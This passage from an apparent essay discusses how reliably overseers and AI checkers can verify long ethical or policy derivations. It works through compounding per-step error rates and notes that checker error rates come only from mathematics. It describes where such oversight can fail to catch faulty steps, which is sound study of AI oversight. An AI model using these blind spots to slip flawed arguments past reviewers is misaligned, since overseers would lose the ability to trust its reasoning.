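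Many ordinary principles also have exceptions, such as the principle that people should keep their promises. A step that applies such a principle may be reasonable without being guaranteed. If a derivation has 20 such steps and each independently has a 97 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only about 54 per cent. A checker could correctly approve every step as reasonable, but the derivation would still only weakly support its conclusion.

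An overseer also has fewer ways to test an ethical claim than a mathematical one. A mathematician can try a formula on small numbers or search for a counterexample. The closest equivalent in ethics is to apply a principle to a case where the overseer is sure of the right answer. But a surprising conclusion may conflict with the judgement the overseer would use to test it. They can't learn from a surprising argument if they always trust that judgement over the derivation, but never trusting it would take away one of the few tests they have.

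Nobody appears to have measured e or m for derivations of this kind. The error rates for AI checkers all come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree whether a step is faulty, so there is little reason to expect the same rates for ethical or policy arguments. Experimenters could plant shifts of meaning in long arguments and count how many readers notice. The false-alarm rate, f, would be harder to measure, because experts may disagree about which of the other steps are sound.

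For 90 per cent confidence that a 300-step derivation contains no missed fault, r, the chance that a given step contains a missed fault, has to be at most about 0.035 per cent. If the checker missed 30 per cent of faults, the author could make at most about one faulty step in 850. An overseer has no measurements to show whether an AI system, or a person, reasons that reliably in ordinary language.
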